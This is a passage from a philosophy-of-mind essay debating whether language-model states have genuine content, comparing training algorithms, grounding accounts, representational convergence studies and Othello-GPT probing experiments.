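The sceptic can reply, with good reason, that no observation of the model would favour Koch over Hattiangadi and Schoubye. Two people who agree about a hill's height and shape but disagree about whether it is a mountain are arguing about the word "mountain". A common test for such a dispute is to forbid the contested word and see what disagreement remains. Without "meaning", "reference" and "content", Koch can say that a chain of use leads to the answer, Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that no communicative intention lies behind it, and each side can accept what the other says.

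The parties might still disagree about truth. If Poland had moved its capital to Kraków, Koch would count the model's answer as a false statement. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that the model had stated nothing, although it might have given its user a false belief. The sceptic can also forbid the words "false" and "statement", but a long enough list of forbidden words can make any dispute look verbal. A better test is whether the rival principles can fail in cases that don't involve language models.

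Examples can count against these accounts. Koch's principle about continuity has to fit Evans's example of "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland. It came to name the island even though the people who changed its use meant to follow earlier speakers. This change is hard to explain if a name keeps its reference until someone decides to use it differently. Koch responds that models would also refer on Evans's theory, which allows such changes. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to explain how the accidental photocopy can be meaningful, perhaps by appealing to the original author's intentions. If either side were merely stipulating a use for "meaning", it could ignore these examples. The sceptic may say that the examples only show how people already use the word "refer", and that this usage could leave the case of language models undecided.

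Researchers could also look for evidence on whether a model's states are about the world or about text. Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to fit the facts about capitals more closely, then adjusting them to fit the patterns in the text, and comparing how much each change improves the model's performance. The facts and the patterns will differ for some countries, since "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". Chen and colleagues did something similar with locations. When they moved activations away from the values that fitted a city's true coordinates, the models got worse at naming the country the city was in. But they didn't test how well the activations fitted patterns in the text, and they scored answers for truth, although the models had only been through pretraining. Williams would score such models by the probability of the text they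 produce. The full test could show which relation a model exploits, but only after researchers had chosen a standard of success on other grounds.

Grindrod suggests a way to accept part of the sceptic's reply. Michaelson and Nowak have argued that when a speaker says "that" while pointing at one thing and intending another, the word can have more than one semantic value. Similarly, communicative intentions could be one route to meaning, and models could take a different one. Koch and the opposing side would then each be describing a real relation, and their argument over which one to call "meaning" would be verbal. What each relation depends on would still be a substantive question. Koch could be wrong, for example, that pretraining secures continuity of use.

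To show that the remaining dispute is about more than a name, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to find something important that requires meaning in their sense. Knowledge doesn't, since they grant that people can gain it from meaningless output. Responsibility for what one says is a more promising candidate, but a 2024 Canadian case counts against it. A tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal had to decide what the chatbot had told the passenger and who was responsible for it, and neither decision required finding that the chatbot had intended anything.

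## Multiple realisability: the same selection carried out by different algorithms

A training description, whether narrow or broad, covers one run, with its own corpus, optimiser and judges. Defenders of grounding accounts can reply that their claims are more general. If a state is about the Seine because some process selected it for carrying information about the river, it shouldn't matter which algorithm did the selecting, and we could not tell from a description of one algorithm which of its features make the state about the Seine.

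This reply adapts an argument about the mind. In the 1960s, Putnam objected to the theory that pain is a kind of brain state. An octopus can presumably be in pain, although its nervous system is very different from a mammal's. Putnam proposed that pain is whatever state plays a certain role in an animal, such as registering injury and making the animal avoid it. Philosophers call such a state multiply realisable, because different mechanisms can produce it. Fodor generalised the point in "Special Sciences" (1974). Economists have laws about exchanges of money, which people can make with banknotes, cheques or strings of wampum. A physicist could describe every one of these exchanges without finding a shared physical property that explains why the laws hold.

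The argument about content goes like this:

1. A state has its content because some process selected it for carrying information about something.
2. Gradient descent, random mutation with selection, preference tuning and animal learning can all select states for this.
3. A description of any one of these mechanisms leaves out what they have in common.

Conclusion: a grounding account identifies something that no description of a single training mechanism does.

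Premise 1 is the function-based account itself, so the argument won't persuade anyone who rejects that account. Premise 2 requires that the mechanisms differ and that each one carries out selection.

### Mutation that averages out to gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, study a way of training a network without calculating a gradient. The software adds a small random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It keeps this mutation if the loss stays the same or falls. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise restores the old weights. With β = 10, it keeps about 37% of mutations that raise the loss by 0.1 and less than 1% of those that raise it by 0.5.

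For small mutations, the average value of a weight x changes according to

d⟨x⟩/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∂U/∂x,

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If β is 10 and σ is 0.1, the rate is 10 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.05. To see why, take a single weight for which the loss has slope g. Uphill and downhill mutations are equally common, so they would cancel out if the software kept them all. But it rejects an uphill mutation of size ε with a probability of about βgε. Half of all mutations are uphill, so the rejections shift the weight downhill by βgσ²/2 on average.

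The result assumes that the loss is a fixed function of the weights and that βΔU is well below 1. With β = 10 and σ = 0.1, this means the slope must also be well below 1. The result also applies only to the average of many runs from the same starting weights. At a slope of 0.1, the average shift is only 0.005 per step, while a typical mutation is about 0.1, so noise dominates any single run. In one test, single runs looked little like gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 runs came close to it. The largest network tested had 7,489 weights.

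These limits matter for content because a model is the product of one run, not an average of runs. On a selected-effects theory, content also depends on the model's history. The mutation procedure tries out variants and discards some, whereas gradient descent calculates a direction without building the alternatives, so the two may not both be selection even though they have the same average result.

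### Evolution strategies on language models

Researchers now fine-tune large models by a related method, the evolution strategy. In each round, the software makes N copies of the model, adds a different random change ε to the weights of each copy, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original by

Δθ = (α/N)(Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N),

where α sets the size of the step and Z is the number of standard deviations by which a copy's score exceeds the group's average. The original therefore moves towards changes that did relatively well and away from those that did relatively badly.

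In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues applied this to every weight in models with up to eight billion weights. They needed only 30 copies per round, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, for example 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A Qwen model with seven billion weights improved from 31.2% to 66.8%, while the better of two gradient-based reinforcement learning methods brought it to 55.1%. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) objects that the study relied mostly on one dataset and didn't thoroughly examine what models lose as training continues.

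Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, made a broader comparison with GRPO, a gradient-based method that compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same prompt. They trained copies of the same four-billion-weight model on four tasks.

| Measure | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Countdown (20.5% before training) | 75.1% | 74.5% |
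| Distance the weights moved during Countdown training | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Share of weights that hardly changed in that training | 3.8% | 88.0% |
| General-knowledge score after all four tasks in turn (77.5% before) | 73.8% | 78.3% |

The two methods also moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions. Hoy and colleagues' explanation is that the weights can change in many directions without affecting the task. Gradient descent doesn't push the weights along these directions, but the evolution strategy makes them drift along them at random. The expected square of the distance they drift is α²Td/N for T rounds, d weights and N copies. With α = 0.00075, 100 rounds, four billion weights and 30 copies, the distance comes to about 87, almost exactly what they measured.

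This is better evidence for premise 2 than the result about small mutations, because very different mechanisms produced similar gains in accuracy. But both versions started from the same base model, already trained by gradient descent. The states that carry information about numbers probably came from that earlier training, and fine-tuning may only have changed how the model uses them. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the two versions use the same internal states to solve the puzzles.

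The choice of algorithm can limit what training selects for. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used an evolution strategy because the reward depended on how the model's direct answer fitted with a separate answer about its own knowledge. Ordinary gradient training treats the two answers as independent examples, so it couldn't optimise the fit between them directly.

### Whether gradient descent is selection

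A method called an "evolution strategy" doesn't necessarily select anything. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that a model can keep improving while every altered copy does worse than the original. Suppose the original scores 0.80, and two copies with exactly opposite changes score 0.74 and 0.70. The update moves the original slightly towards the better copy. If the score along this line is 0.80 + 0.02x − 0.08x², with the copies at x = 1 and x = −1, then moving to x = 0.1 raises the score to 0.8012, because the better copy had gone too far in a useful direction. Dailey and colleagues also tried taking a small step towards only the best of 30 copies, but this worked less well than the weighted average.

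No copy survives such a round. If selection means that some variants outlast others, then the method doesn't select among models. If it selects anything, that must be something smaller than a model, such as a direction of change or a pattern of weights.

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, defines an item's function as the activity that contributed to its being reproduced *or retained* more than other items in its population. His main example is competition between connections in the brain. If experimenters cover one of a kitten's eyes from birth, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. If they cover both eyes, most cells continue to respond to either, so disuse alone can't explain the change. The connections from the open eye must have driven out the others, and Garson concludes that they acquired a new function by doing so.

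Garson adds a population requirement to rule out cases like rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, but hardness isn't a function of rocks. Garson says this is because one rock's survival makes little or no difference to most of the others. Garson also denies that a connection between neurons acquires a new function merely by growing stronger when one neuron often activates the other (Hebb's rule), because this involves no competition.

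It is hard to say whether a network in training contains a population in this sense, because there is only one network at a time and the competitors would have to be inside it. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as the initial variation, from which gradient descent amplifies useful patterns and diminishes others. Strengthening one pattern affects how much gradient descent strengthens the others. In pretraining, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score (the number the network turns into a probability) is p − 1, where p is the token's probability. If one pattern raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, the slope shrinks from −0.5 to −0.1, so gradient descent does less to strengthen any other pattern that favours the same token. But it needn't remove the weaker pattern, whereas a muscle fibre in a newborn rat starts with several nerve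 connections and soon loses all but one. On Garson's theory, it is therefore uncertain whether gradient descent gives a model's states functions, and the answer could differ from one state to the next.

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) defines cumulative selection without requiring a population. A system's features must vary randomly, some of its states must last longer than others, and each state must last about as long as recent ones did. Guessing a 23-letter phrase once a second, and starting over after every failure, would take around 10²⁵ years. Keeping each correct letter would reduce this to about ten minutes, even with a single sheet of paper. Arthur counts stochastic gradient descent as cumulative selection because random batches vary the weights, the weights change more slowly near an optimum, and a low learning rate keeps successive states similar. The gradient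 biases the variation, but Arthur sees little harm in allowing this and compares it with selective breeding.

Arthur offers these as conditions for adaptation, but they are too weak to confer functions. A marble in a gently shaken bowl moves randomly, stays longest near the bottom and never jumps far, yet its position has no function. The comparison is close because Whitelam and colleagues took their result from the physics of particles that slide towards low energy while noise jostles them. If particles without functions obey the same equation, the equation can't be what gives a model's states their functions.

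Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that natural selection and learning from feedback can both explain why something persists by citing its effects, and that this gives the thing a standard of success. Persisting because of an effect isn't enough. A leak in a gas hose might persist because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it, but the leak isn't for poisoning people. Butlin therefore follows Shea in counting only certain processes, including natural selection and learning from feedback. A marble has no outputs to reward or correct, so it can't learn from feedback. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, some internal pattern might correlate with pictures of pandas. Training would then tend to preserve weights that lead from this pattern to the output "panda" *because* of the correlation.

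Butlin's view best supports premise 2, since it requires neither rivals nor discarded variants. It also limits what the argument can establish, because Butlin thinks goals require more than functions. A reinforcement learning system has goals if it learns which outputs lead to later rewards. Engineers could train a second system on labelled examples to imitate everything the first one does. The imitator would have no goals, even though parts of it would have functions. The learning method could therefore determine whether a system has goals without changing the functions of its parts.

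In *Learning and selection*, Kingsbury (2008) denies that learning is generally selection. Selection, on this account, requires some form of copying. A person who reads that Paris is the capital of France may never have considered another city. A language model does give every token some probability before a training update, but those alternatives are possible outputs, and nothing copies them.

Kingsbury also argues that selection wouldn't give beliefs functions even if it did give functions to concepts. Suppose a blade, a cog and a handle from other devices accidentally come together to form something that opens cans. Each part keeps its own function, but the whole isn't for opening cans. Similarly, training might select one of a model's states for carrying information about the Seine and another for carrying information about Lyon. It wouldn't follow that a new combination of them, which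 represents the Seine as running through Lyon, has any function. Kingsbury allows that a belief could have content because its component concepts do, whether or not it has a function of its own. Anyone who defends a selection-based account of content this way needs a rule for how contents combine, because selection supplies only the contents of the individual concepts.

### "Loss minimisation" as a rival general term

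A sceptic can accept that the mechanisms differ and reply that engineers already have a term for what they share. All the artificial methods minimise a loss, if a low reward counts as a high loss. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes an even more general law, derived by Frank:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

Here f is a force, M a metric that reshapes it, b a bias and ξ noise. With suitable choices for these, the law covers gradient descent, Newton's method, Bayesian updating and natural selection, and it has no term for functions or content. If that absence showed that a model's states have no functions, it would show the same about hearts, which are products of natural selection.

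"Loss minimisation" is too general to replace the grounding account, because training on the real travel guide and on the accidental copy minimises the same loss through the same updates. The term also covers both changes that lowered the loss and changes that merely happened along the way, which made up nearly all the movement in Hoy and colleagues' evolution strategy. The sceptic can fix both problems by including the author's visit to Paris and separating useful changes from drift. The description would then be that a state persisted because it carried information about Paris that helped to lower the loss. This includes everything premise 1 requires of the state's history and omits only the claim that the state therefore has content, so generality helps the defender less than it seemed to.

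Jaegwon Kim raised a different problem for multiply realised kinds in 1992, also using the example of jade. Jade can be either of two minerals, jadeite or nephrite, and tests on any number of jadeite samples give no evidence about nephrite. If the mechanisms that select states have as little in common as the two minerals, then what researchers learn about states selected by gradient descent won't apply to animals, or even to evolution strategies. In the experiment above, GRPO preserved the model's general knowledge while the evolution strategy eroded it. If the mechanisms do have something important in common, the sceptic will ask why engineers couldn't describe it directly.

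Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that multiple realisation is as common as philosophers assume. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), they argue that the differences between two mechanisms must bear on how each does the job. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour realise the same kind of mechanism, while a corkscrew with levers differs in a relevant way from one that the user pulls. By this standard, Whitelam and colleagues' result is weak support for premise 2, because the better random mutation matches gradient descent, the more it looks like the same process with noise added. GRPO and the evolution strategy are a more convincing pair, but their side effects also differ more. A defender of premise 2 needs mechanisms that select in different ways but agree in whatever fixes content, and nobody can identify such a pair without first having a theory of what fixes content.

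### How much detail an explanation needs

Stephen Yablo's work on mental causation gives a reason to doubt that the most detailed explanation is always the best. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. "It was scarlet" is too specific an explanation, since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. "It was coloured" is too general, since the pigeon would have ignored blue. "It was red" is proportionate to the effect. James Woodward's related test allows a general explanation to leave out a detail if changing that detail, while keeping the general factor fixed, would make no difference to the effect.

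The right amount of detail depends on what is being explained. Arthur similarly notes that one trait of an organism may be explained by its being a fern and another by its being a plant. The fact that training rewarded correct solutions may be enough to explain why the four-billion-weight model reached about 75% on Countdown, because both algorithms reached that score. But to explain why the model's general knowledge declined, one has to mention the evolution strategy.

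If the question is why S is about the Seine, "training minimised a loss" seems too general, and a list of every gradient step seems too specific. "A process selected S for carrying information about the river" looks proportionate. But the parties disagree about what S is about, and even about whether it is about anything, whereas anyone can see that the pigeon pecks. Koch, for example, ties the reference of words to a chain of use, and someone who extended this view to internal states would find the demand for selection too specific. Proportionality can't settle which explanation is best until the parties agree on what needs explaining. Also, Yablo and Woodward were writing about causes, so a defender has to argue separately that the test works for constitutive explanations.

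Both sides could agree that the model names the right river however the user words the question. A proportionate explanation is that the model has a state that carries information about the river and uses that state in all these cases. The model would answer in the same way if a different algorithm had produced the state, as the defender hoped to show. But so would the swamp model, which has the same weights and no training history. For this effect, proportionality supports an explanation that mentions information and its use, and leaves out both the algorithm and the history of selection on which the function-based account relies.

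## Whether one account of content can cover animals, people and AI systems

Defenders of grounding accounts claim that one account can explain the content of states in animals, people and machines, whereas a training description covers one system at a time. Even networks of the same kind may need different training descriptions, because engineers can train them with different algorithms, such as gradient descent and evolution strategies. Jacob (2015), in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, finds Millikan's theory impressive partly because it applies "in a single stroke" to representations inside a brain and to the conventional signs of a public language. AI systems would be a further application. The value of such breadth depends on whether the account gives definite answers about very different systems, and on whether those answers have independent support.

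### The same conditions for a frog, a reader and a robot

A frog's prey detector easily meets the function-based account's conditions. A passing fly makes certain nerve cells fire, which triggers a snap, and natural selection kept this arrangement because snapping at such things fed earlier frogs. Someone who has only read about quarks has no such contact with them, but physicists' findings reach the reader through books, diagrams and teachers, and Coelho Mollo and Millière count that as an adequate link. They call a state basic if its content doesn't derive from other states with content. Edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex are basic, but shape detectors further along are not, because they build on the edge detectors. A thought about quarks is also derived, but it is about quarks regardless of who interprets it. On this account, a text-only language model's states can be about the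 world in the same derived way.

Word2Vec, an early and widely used method for turning words into vectors, has neither attention nor fine-tuning, according to a talk notice from Umeå University. It gives each word a single vector and adjusts the vectors to help predict which words occur near each other. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies a version of teleosemantics to one such algorithm and concludes that the vectors describe the contexts in which words appear. The vector for "uranium" would then be about the word's usual neighbours, not the metal. Mallory also classes word vectors as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for signals that both describe a situation and direct a response, as a beaver's tail slap does. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that if teleosemantic theories treat simple signals this way, they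 must treat all representations this way. In that case, the label would not distinguish word vectors from anything else with content.

Images make less difference than one might expect. CLIP is a model that learns to match photographs with captions. For image i in a batch, the loss is

L = −log(e^(s_ii) / Σ_j e^(s_ij)),

where s_ij measures the similarity between the vectors for image i and caption j. A second term does the same for each caption. Suppose a photograph of a dog scores 4 with its own caption, 2 with "a horse in a field" and 1 with "a plate of pasta". The loss is 0.17, and it would be 0.72 if the horse caption also scored 4. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP's states are about dogs, even though people pointed cameras at real dogs to make the pictures. Training rewards only the matching, which in their view gives the states no clear function that involves the world. In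 Flamingo, another model that takes images as input, engineers connect an image encoder to a language model whose weights stay fixed, so the images add nothing to whatever referential grounding the language model already had.

Coelho Mollo and Millière treat robots the same way. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller moves the robot. Nobody adjusts the language model when the robot drops a cup, so the body contributes nothing to what the model's states are about. RT-2 and OpenVLA turn camera images and instructions into movements, and engineers do update these models' weights so that the movements achieve goals. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this plausibly gives some states functions tied to the objects the robot handles, and they make a similar point about newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics. But much of this training consists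 of imitating recorded movements, so success may affect the weights only through the people who made and chose the recordings, just as truth affects them through a judge in preference tuning.

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. In the first version of their paper, they argued this with an imaginary implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have rich sensorimotor grounding and far more information about the world than a text-only model but, like that model, would learn only from data that people had produced.

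Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but regards it as something organisms achieve by encountering the world. This view is just as general, but it implies that the frog and the reader have referential grounding and language models don't. Generality alone therefore can't show which view is right.

### What a training description would say

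The table lists the fact that decides each case and where someone could find it.

| System | Verdict | Deciding fact | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog's prey detector | About prey, or something close to it | Snapping at such things fed earlier frogs | Evolutionary biology |
| Person who has read about quarks | About quarks | The person learned from people who had studied them | The person's education and the history of physics |
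| Word2Vec | About the contexts of words, according to Mallory | Training rewarded the prediction of nearby words | Narrow training description |
| Text-only model tuned for accuracy | About the world, where judges checked the facts | What the judges were responding to | Broad description only |
| CLIP | Doubtful | Training rewarded only matching | Narrow description |
| SayCan's language model | Whatever it was about before | Its weights stayed fixed | Narrow description |
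| RT-2 and OpenVLA | Plausibly about things the robot handles | Training favoured movements that achieve goals | Broad description, if people chose the recordings for their success |

Architecture decides none of these cases. SayCan and RT-2 both connect a language model to a robot, but the verdicts differ because engineers trained only one of the language models on robot actions. The sceptic is right that an engineer could supply every deciding fact about the machines. But a log that records SayCan's fixed weights also records its cameras and motors, and nothing in it implies that the weights matter more to content. The function-based account picks out the same kind of fact in the log as in the natural history of frogs, so it generalises to that extent, though this might be the wrong kind of fact.

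### Discovery or loose conditions

Some of the verdicts are hard to reconcile. If Othello-GPT's states are about the board because tracking it helps to predict moves, then CLIP's states should be about dogs, because telling dogs from horses helps to match photographs with captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that nothing in CLIP's training favours tracking the world beyond what matching requires. But Othello-GPT's training didn't favour tracking the board beyond what prediction required either, so they need some other difference between the two models.

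The conditions may also let in too much. In a comment on the blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak asked about PID controllers, which are standard devices for keeping something like an oven at a set temperature. The controller sets the heat to

u = K_P e + K_I ∫e dt + K_D (de/dt),

where e is the gap between the set temperature and the actual one. An engineer tunes the three constants until the oven behaves well. The running total of past gaps carries information about the oven, the controller uses it, and the engineer kept the settings because using it worked. Taken literally, the conditions imply that the total represents how far the oven has been from its target. A defender can accept this, which makes content very common, or add a condition that excludes it. The extra condition would need some justification besides the wish to keep controllers out.

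The account isn't empty, because it excludes some systems, such as the swamp model, but this doesn't show that its verdicts are correct. Chemists who define an acid as a substance that gives up protons can test a new substance by seeing how it reacts. Nobody has a comparable test, independent of any theory of content, for whether CLIP's states are about dogs. Until someone finds one, it is premature to call the verdicts on machines discoveries, because they follow from extending a theory of animal content.

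### Models that come to resemble one another

Measurements of similarity between models might seem to offer an independent test. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that even models of text and models of images grow more alike as they improve, because both approximate the same reality. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) gives a strong version of the idea, in which training, architecture and type of input seem to have little influence on the final representation.

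Huh and colleagues relied on the overlap between nearest neighbours. Researchers give images to one model and the matching captions to another. For each item i, they find the k items whose vectors are closest in each model, N_f(i) and N_g(i), and calculate

alignment = (1/n) Σ_i |N_f(i) ∩ N_g(i)| / k,

where n is the number of items. If k is 10 and the two models share three neighbours for a typical item, the alignment is 0.3. With 1,024 items, chance would give about 0.01.

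Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found the evidence weaker than the hypothesis requires. They point out that the original study used only 1,024 text–image pairs, which reveal only coarse structure. With more pairs, k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, has to grow in proportion or the alignment collapses. If k is 10 for 1,024 pairs, it would be almost 10,000 for a million, and a picture's nearest neighbours would then include thousands of loosely related ones. They also found that, among recent models, alignment no longer rises with the strength of the language model.

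Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for chance similarity, which grows with model size. They estimated it by shuffling the items and measuring similarity again. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that after this correction, alignment largely stopped growing with model size on measures of overall similarity but still grew on measures of shared neighbours. Larger models' representations were more alike in which items were close together, but not in how close those items were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange criteria for similarity between models in a mathematical ordering called a lattice. They place the convergence that Huh and colleagues claimed at the top and the neighbour overlap that Huh and colleagues measured near the bottom.

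Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, defend a related claim without the Platonic interpretation. They argue that separately trained encodings of text, images, sound and brain activity share an underlying geometry. In one study they cite, Aho and colleagues gave a simulated learner some known pairs of words and images, then had it match two new words with two new images by comparing their similarities to the known ones. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. Schnaus and colleagues classified images without any paired examples and reached 51.1% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, where guessing gives 10%. Some of the other evidence is much weaker. When He and colleagues compared the similarities between words in two language models with those in listeners' brain responses,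 the better model's average correlation was only about 0.09.

Ramidi and Scharp suggest that the shared geometry might come from the embedding algorithms, from the way human brains process information or from conditions on Earth. Even perfect alignment wouldn't show that two models' states have the same content. The models trained on the real and the accidental travel guides to Paris would be perfectly aligned because their weights are identical, but on the function-based account only one has states about Paris. One structure can also fit several subjects. A ring of twelve states could match twelve evenly spaced hues or the hours on a clock. A frog and a biologist can both represent flies even though their representations have little structure in common. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (2023) also holds that matching geometry is neither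 necessary nor sufficient for reference.

The results are relevant to whether a model's states are only about text. If an image model has never processed a sentence, a pattern it shares with a text model is unlikely to be specific to language. But people took the photographs and wrote the sentences, so the pattern may reflect what people notice and how they sort it. Landau and Keren recommend studying which later parts of a model use a state, and for what task, instead of comparing activations in the abstract.

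### Alien contents and alien theories

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, made theories of human content more general by removing the details that apply only to humans. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. Engineers trained it on millions of old cases to reproduce the scores that human assessors had given. Lucie asks what *makes* "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness, and she can't find the answer by examining the network's weights. Cappelen and Dever look for it in the network's causal history, using a more abstract version of Kripke's account of how people first attach a name to a thing.

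Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider whether this strategy is too conservative. They imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data and traffic logs to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances of one factor, for which people have no word or concept. In a more extreme case, a system keeps redesigning the way it draws maps until nobody can recognise them as maps. Cappelen and Dever think people could still cope with such contents, either by finding human contents that play a similar role or by adopting a new word for the alien category and deferring to the system's use.

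A general account can accommodate alien *content*. A frog's state may not match "fly", "food" or any other human category, and teleosemantics was designed for such cases. Alien *metasemantics*, in which a different kind of fact gives an AI system's states their content, is a bigger threat to a general account. Coelho Mollo and Millière now accept that the best theory for neural networks may differ substantially from the best one for animals. They add that any such theory should still distinguish content from correlation, explain error, identify the vehicles that carry content, and help predict what happens when researchers intervene on them.

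If they are right to allow this, the generality reply fails in its original form, because no one set of conditions would cover all the cases. Only the job that a theory of content has to do would remain general. That is a weaker kind of generality, since knowing the job doesn't reveal what content depends on in any particular system. Similarly, nobody could work out when a buyer comes to own a house just from knowing what ownership is for. In France, this can happen as soon as the parties agree on the sale, whereas in Germany ownership passes only with an entry in the land register.

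Cappelen and Dever hope to use a higher-level theory, which they call meta-metasemantics, to choose between theories of content. In 2021 they suggested, roughly, preferring the theory on which a system's interpreters gain the most knowledge. This criterion might apply to frogs, people and machines, but it makes content depend partly on interpreters, which Coelho Mollo and Millière set out to avoid. If the right theory for neural networks applied only to systems trained by gradient descent, it would be hardly more general than a description of their training. Its defenders would then have to rely on the difference between causal and constitutive explanation rather than its generality.

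### Which part of an agent has the content

Many AI systems now combine a language model with tools, a memory and a program that runs the model repeatedly. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the base model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system or an extended loop of tool use. Even a single network may not have one answer, since Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a network could contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats.

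Suppose a language model agent allocates hotel rooms. On Monday it gets a sensor reading and writes "Room 12: no heating" in a file. On Wednesday a plumber mends the heating. On Thursday the model reads the file and gives a guest another room. Something in the system misrepresents room 12, most obviously the outdated note. The model's activations on Thursday match the note exactly, so whether they are accurate depends on whether they are about the note or the room.

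No process selected this note, and the model's weights stopped changing before the heating failed. A defender could compare the note to a single slap of a beaver's tail, which gets its content from the function of slapping in general. If engineers trained the model to write and use notes, and rewarded it for good bookings, then this note could be about the room because of the function that training gave to notes. If the hotel added the file to a finished model, the case is more like SayCan's body, and the note may have only the content its English words already have. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that AI systems may need a more modular theory, in which different components get their content from different histories.

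The case also raises a problem for the redescription objection. Neither the narrow nor the broad training description includes the heating failure, which happened after training ended. The sceptic can add the sensor reading, the note and the plumber's visit, but must then decide whose history to record. If engineers replaced the model on Tuesday night, the note would survive and a different network would read it on Thursday. Whether the old model's training still mattered to the note's content would depend on whether that content came from the old model, from the English language or from the agent as a whole.

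## Whether claims about content help predict what a model does

According to the idleness version of the redescription objection, a state may really be about a river or a hotel room, but this explains nothing further about what the model does. One way to test this is to see whether claims about content help people make predictions they couldn't easily make otherwise.

A model can be described by how engineers trained it, how its parts now work, or what its states represent. Researchers who know the training data can predict roughly where the model will do well. If they know the weights, they can predict any single output exactly, but may learn little from it about the next prompt. A claim about content should cover many prompts and also imply what will happen if researchers change only one state. Board games are good for testing this because researchers know exactly what the right content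 would be.

### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer network, to continue lists of moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty, and they gave it no description of the board or the rules.

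The researchers trained one version of the network on championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the top prediction of the version trained on random games was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that the network hadn't memorised games, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the network without any game that began with it. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

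Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's activations. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of activations, were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. Probes with an extra layer of their own were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, but about 26% of the time on an untrained network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this result to finding two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that matches the exact state of a game you are playing. The grid would suggest that someone was following the game, but not that they looked at it before choosing a move.

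So Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, and then let the network finish its calculation. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the same edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The training games contain no such boards, but someone who takes the activations to represent squares can predict the network's moves there too.

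The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs by colour rather than by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes for "black" and "white" reached only about 75% accuracy, while linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6%. A direction for "mine" corresponds to black discs on one turn and white discs on the next. Adding such a direction to the activations changed a disc's owner with 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the edit. Adding an "empty" direction removed a disc with 0.02 errors, against 2.73. They also found a direction for discs flipped by the latest move, but subtracting it worked less well, with 0.486 errors against 1.686.

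### What the board leaves out

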